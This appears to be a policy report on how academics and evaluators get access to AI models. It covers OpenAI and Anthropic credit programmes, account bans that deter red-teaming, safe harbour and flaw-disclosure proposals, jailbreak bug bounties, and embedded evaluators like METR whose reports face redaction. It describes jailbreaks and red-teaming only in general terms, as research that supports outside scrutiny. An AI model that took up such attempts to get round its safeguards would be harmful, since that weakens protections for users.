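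| Kind of access | Who qualifies | What they receive | Who selects them | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT accounts from OpenAI | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers in seven groups of science and engineering subjects | Three ChatGPT Plus accounts for up to 12 months | OpenAI, by lottery in the first round and in order of application in November | The researchers |
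| API credits | Researchers whose projects match the provider's priorities | Up to $1,000 from OpenAI; up to $20,000 from Anthropic for scientific projects | The provider | The researchers, within the provider's policies |
| Testing without permission | Any customer | The ordinary service | Nobody, but the provider can close the account | The researchers, who carry the legal risk |
| Work inside the company | A handful of evaluation organisations | Internal tools and information | The provider | The evaluators, except for what the company redacts or delays |

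### Free ChatGPT accounts for scientists

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a programme to give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free accounts by the end of 2027. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) lists literature reviews, grant applications, data analysis and programming among the intended uses. By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 accounts, and decided to choose the first 10,000 by lottery among eligible applicants.

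In November OpenAI raised the total to as many as 200,000 people. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants to eligible researchers, first come, first served. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators. At the usual price of $20 a month per account, a grant covering three people is worth $720 a year.

Access to ChatGPT is useful to a chemist who wants help with a literature review, but it does not give researchers what they need to study the model. To test a model, a researcher has to request an exact snapshot, fix the settings, send large numbers of questions and save every response. In ChatGPT, OpenAI decides which snapshot is behind each name on the menu and puts its own system prompt before the question. Users cannot set a temperature or see token probabilities. A precise score on a 500-question test can take 3,842 runs. Typing one request a minute,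 a researcher would need 64 hours to complete them, if the account's usage limits allowed it, and OpenAI could change the model in the meantime.

The accounts have limits even for research on ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* warns that models and features can differ in the researchers' workspace, so a finding made there may not hold for the version that the public uses. The list of eligible subjects also leaves out psychology, linguistics and political science. Researchers in these fields have good reason to study how chatbots affect people, but they can take part only if an eligible colleague invites them. OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT and combine what it learns with public data.

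One term that helps with contamination is that, by default, OpenAI does not train on anything participants enter. A researcher who tries new test questions in one of these accounts is less likely to leak them into a later model than the teams Balloccu and colleagues counted, who used the ChatGPT website in 2023.

### API credits for research on models

Researchers who want to study a model need the API, and OpenAI has a separate programme for them (R&D World, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). It offers academics and non-profit research organisations up to $1,000 in API credits for work on the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society (OpenAI, *Researcher Access Program FAQ*). That would be enough for many replications, and would have been enough for all five of Angermeir and colleagues' reruns.

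The timing of OpenAI's credits is a bigger difficulty than the amount. OpenAI reviews applications once every three months, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after the review. A team that applied on 14 October 2026, the day OpenAI announced the retirement of several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, would have had its application reviewed in December and received credits in January or February, but the snapshots shut down on 14 January. Credits also expire after a year and do not move with a researcher to a new university. This is awkward for early-career researchers, who change jobs often and whom OpenAI particularly encourages to apply.

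The credits pay only for publicly available models, through the same API that every customer uses. They lower the cost of research but don't make the models more stable or give access to their internal calculations. OpenAI's grants page nevertheless invites proposals on how models work "mechanistically". Its *Researcher Access Program application* omits that subject from a different list, which includes economics and how people interact with AI.

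Anthropic offers more money, but mostly for research that uses Claude as an instrument. Its AI for Science Program favours biology and the life sciences, gives up to $20,000 in credits for six months, and considers applications every month. At the half-price rate for Claude Opus 5.5, $20,000 would pay for about 1.8 million requests, each with 300 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For research on the model itself, Anthropic has an External Researcher Access Program, limited to AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still refers alignment researchers to it. Neither programme includes unreleased models, and the science programme doesn't cover fine-tuning. A political scientist who wanted to measure Claude's political leanings might not clearly fit either programme.

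OpenAI has sometimes let safety researchers test a model before release. In December 2024 it invited applications to try forthcoming models, including o3-mini, through the API. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricts participants to safety research, forbids them to train other models on the outputs and lets OpenAI end their access without notice. It does not limit publication, which is generous for unreleased products. But it allows OpenAI to change the service, so anyone who found a fault would have to repeat the test on the released snapshot before saying that it affected customers.

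### Why account bans deter research

Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, is valuable but can look exactly like misuse. A red-teamer may ask a model for malware or try a jailbreak, which is a way of getting round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off customers if it suspects that they have broken its rules. Researchers with free credits are not exempt. In its science programme, the company takes action whenever rule-breaking requests from an organisation reach a certain rate.

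That rule can also block researchers. For example, a team measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests, and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, might send 1,000 of each. Half of its traffic would then look like abuse, so any threshold low enough to stop an account with 20% harmful requests would also stop this team. The rate covers the whole organisation, and Anthropic advises large research programmes to share a single account, so one red-teamer could cause dozens of colleagues to lose access.

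OpenAI also holds safety researchers to its ordinary usage policies. Its FAQ advises researchers whose accounts appear to have been banned because of their research to appeal. An appeal may restore the account, but it cannot fill the gap the ban leaves in a study that has been running for weeks. Researchers who break a company's terms can also face a claim for breach of contract, and possibly one under American anti-hacking laws.

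These risks can deter research even if companies ban or sue few people. A doctoral student who could lose a year's work may choose a safer subject. Nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to attempt, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The safe harbour proposal

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues compared how the companies behind seven well-known models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini, treated independent testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the study, calls the companies' practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Good-faith researchers could wait for approval from access programmes that did not respond, or test without it and risk losing their accounts.

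Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary promises. The legal promise was not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, such as giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The technical promise was not to suspend these people's accounts for this testing. Because a company can hardly judge good faith fairly when its own product is being tested, they suggested that it let a trusted third party, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or at least set up an appeals process with clear rules and reasons.

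A company's legal promise not to sue good-faith researchers would do little to protect criminals who call themselves researchers. The company could still sue anyone not acting in good faith, and prosecutors would keep all their powers. Someone who sold stolen data or never reported the flaw they found would not meet the promise's conditions.

The objection is much more serious for account bans, which have to happen quickly to be of any use. If customers could restore a suspended account by claiming to do research, abusers would make the claim, and some would go on causing harm while the company investigated. Approving researchers in advance avoids most of this. The provider would know which accounts were running tests, and could cap their requests and keep full records. A reviewer would have to examine only those who had registered, instead of everyone whose account the company had flagged.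 For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a provider could either require researchers to use harmless substitutes or exclude the subject from the promise. An impostor with a convincing university post might still get through, as with any scheme that relies on checking identities.

### Reporting flaws and what Anthropic has adopted

Longpre and a larger group of researchers followed this in 2025 with a proposal on what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who discovers a fault has an established way to report it. Their plan had three parts:

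- a standard report form, which asks for the exact version of the system and the steps that reproduce the fault
- a reporting programme at each provider that accepts many kinds of flaw and protects the people who report them
- a shared centre that passes each report to every company it may concern, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others

Such reports would also help replication, because a dated public record could show that a provider had fixed a fault between two teams' tests. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies collect feedback through forms and email addresses but seldom disclose what they do in response. They recommend arranging fair access for academics and civil society, possibly through legal safe harbours.

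Anthropic has adopted parts of these ideas for particular kinds of flaw. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers weaknesses in the company's computer systems but excludes red-teaming of its models, so any protection it offers does not cover most of the research discussed here. Anthropic's general bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, also excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, which researchers can report by email instead. Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had included such discretion in their comparison of companies.

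Anthropic pays for the jailbreaks it considers most dangerous. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered participants up to $25,000 for a method that reliably defeated an unreleased safeguard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More recently, Anthropic opened a channel for security researchers to submit jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. It may also relax some safeguards for customers it has verified, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

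These measures reward people for finding the faults that worry Anthropic. They do little for someone who studies political bias, invented medical advice or undisclosed changes to a model, such as the limits on AI research that Fable 5 had at launch. A bounty also pays people to report a fault to the company, whether or not the public learns of it. Researchers who receive credits from either company must still follow its ordinary usage rules, so neither grant programme gives academics the general protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

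### What independent researchers say about transparency

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published on 27 October 2026, found that 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed considered developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work. They described the parts of a system where decisions are made as "closed loop layers", which outsiders cannot inspect. The report also found that 55% of the researchers surveyed said their personal safety was getting worse.

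All the respondents were members of the Coalition, which campaigns for access to data and APIs and describes its members as researchers who take no money from the largest technology companies. People who join such a group are more likely than other academics to have been refused something, or to study harms that companies would prefer not to discuss. The Coalition's launch announcement does not give the number of respondents. Even with a random sample of 50 people, the 72% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and this sample was not random. The announcement also does not break the figure down by company or by the type of information that was missing, such as training data or version histories.

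The result is good evidence that the complaint is common among critical researchers, but it doesn't measure what share of academics in general would agree. A chemist with a free ChatGPT account, for example, might never have noticed a problem.

The Coalition also reports that AI companies have sent small non-profit organisations aggressive subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), which a safe harbour for testing would not protect against. It also complains that funders now prefer work on long-term risks from AI to work on present harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. The finances of METR, a non-profit that works inside the companies to evaluate the most serious risks from advanced AI, fit this description. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, although this does not prove that other organisations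 lost money as a result.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's staff can see much of what the Coalition's members cannot. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions. It asks evaluators to have expertise in testing the most advanced models, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

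EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set beforehand, but it also decides whether a passage belongs to one of them. Other evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

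Anthropic compares METR's team to the bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but a bank examiner is employed by a regulator and has the legal power to demand documents. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and nothing in the announced terms would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, shows how redaction can work in practice. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or some 27 weeks of one person's time, which few university groups could spare for a single question about one company.

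METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This is broader than the agreed categories of redaction that EconoTimes describes, perhaps because the work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced those terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

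Readers of this assessment cannot check the argument, so they have to trust METR's judgement, which is a weak basis for a scientific claim. The assessment is still much better than a report with undisclosed deletions, because readers know where the gaps are and can give the conclusion less weight.

In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). A short delay makes sense if a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI has not yet fixed. It is harder to justify when customers already rely on the model, because they keep using it without knowing about the problem. Setting a maximum delay and publishing it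 in advance would limit how long customers go without this information.

METR's reliance on companies for access threatens its independence more than their financial support does. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens, mainly to analyse data. It also acknowledges receiving access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR could pay for the tokens itself, but it could not buy internal data that a company decided to withhold.

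### The conditions in the September letter

A month before Anthropic's announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, replied with an open letter. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Three of the letter's conditions are easy to compare with the terms the companies have since announced.

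| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The same access to systems, data, tools and offices as an internal assessor | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Within a range of questions agreed for each organisation |
| Freedom to publish | No veto, but Anthropic decides what falls within the redaction categories | Independent publication, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
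| Several evaluators with different specialities in each company | One organisation with employee-like access, and others with less | Four organisations |

On this comparison, Anthropic comes closer to what the letter asks for on depth of access, and OpenAI comes closer on the number of evaluators. Neither company fully meets the letter's condition on publication. The letter also asks for unhindered access to the company's board and for protection against pressure and retaliation. Outsiders will learn how firm those protections are only when an evaluator reaches a conclusion the company dislikes.

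METR belongs to the forum that wrote the letter, and its staff had been working at Anthropic since August, so it was helping to set conditions for work it was already doing. This calls for some caution about the demand for wide access, but less about the demand that companies admit several competing evaluators.

Access alone does not make a good evaluation. In EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that evaluators need expertise in the particular system, that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Hugging Face has an interest here because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work. Her last point still applies to all of the embedded evaluators' work, because a second team cannot repeat their measurements unless the developer invites it too.

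Most academics would gain little directly from these arrangements, because evaluators examine serious risks and do not run experiments for linguists or political scientists. But evaluators could check promises that outsiders now have to trust. An evaluator with access to the servers could confirm that the weights behind a snapshot had not changed, or that a provider had searched its training data for a test's contents as thoroughly as it said.

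### Selection by the provider or by an independent body

Providers choose the researchers in every formal programme described above, but with varying discretion. For its free ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI drew lots among eligible applicants in the summer and accepted them in the order they applied in November. Neither method depends on its opinion of a project, although first come, first served favours people who hear the news early. For API credits, OpenAI considers how well a proposal fits its own research priorities. Embedded evaluators get access through individual agreements. Selection is therefore most neutral for the ChatGPT accounts, which let researchers learn the least about the model.

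A small calculation shows why this matters to readers. Suppose 20 teams would like to test a model, and eight of them have the skill and persistence to find a serious fault. If a lottery admits four teams, the chance that it picks none of the eight is

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 10%

Four favourable reports from those teams would be fairly strong evidence that the fault did not exist. But if the provider picks the teams and can guess which ones are likely to find the fault, it can ensure four favourable reports even if the fault exists. Readers who don't know how the provider chose the teams can't rule this out, so even an honest provider's reports are weaker evidence.

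The published terms contain no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has turned away critics, and both have given access to METR, whose reports have included criticism of them. But bias in the smaller programmes would be hard to detect, because Anthropic does not send individual replies to unsuccessful applicants for its science credits, and neither company's programme pages list how many proposals it rejects in each subject. Publishing those numbers once a year would take almost no effort.

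Providers are well placed to choose who gets access. They know which tests could expose customers' data or help someone build a weapon, they pay for the computing, and they can decide quickly. Each outside organisation with special access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can reasonably require good security before it opens its internal systems to anyone.

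That argument supports a security check by the provider, but it does not require the provider to judge the research question or the researcher's opinions. A university consortium, a funding agency or a regulator could choose projects on scientific merit. The provider could then object only on security grounds it had published beforehand, and its reasons would be on record. The EU already has a similar procedure under the Digital Services Act. National regulators vet researchers who want data from the largest online platforms, including social media, and search engines. The company then has to supply the data, but it can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets.

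An independent body would add delay, which matters when a model lasts little more than a year. It would need reviewers who understand both the science and the risks, and many such people have worked for the companies or hope to. Without legal authority, it could choose researchers but could not make a provider admit them. The extra procedure would hardly be worthwhile for a $1,000 grant, and a lottery among sound proposals would remove most of the provider's influence with much less effort. The case for an independent body is strongest for access to internal systems, where places are few and readers cannot check the results.

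Independent selection also achieves little if the company still controls the text. An evaluator appointed by a regulator could lose the key evidence to redaction, as METR did. The same outside body could settle disputes over redactions by reading the disputed passage in confidence and ruling within a few weeks on whether it belongs to an agreed category. Anthropic would then no longer judge its own redactions, and competitors would still not see its secrets. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
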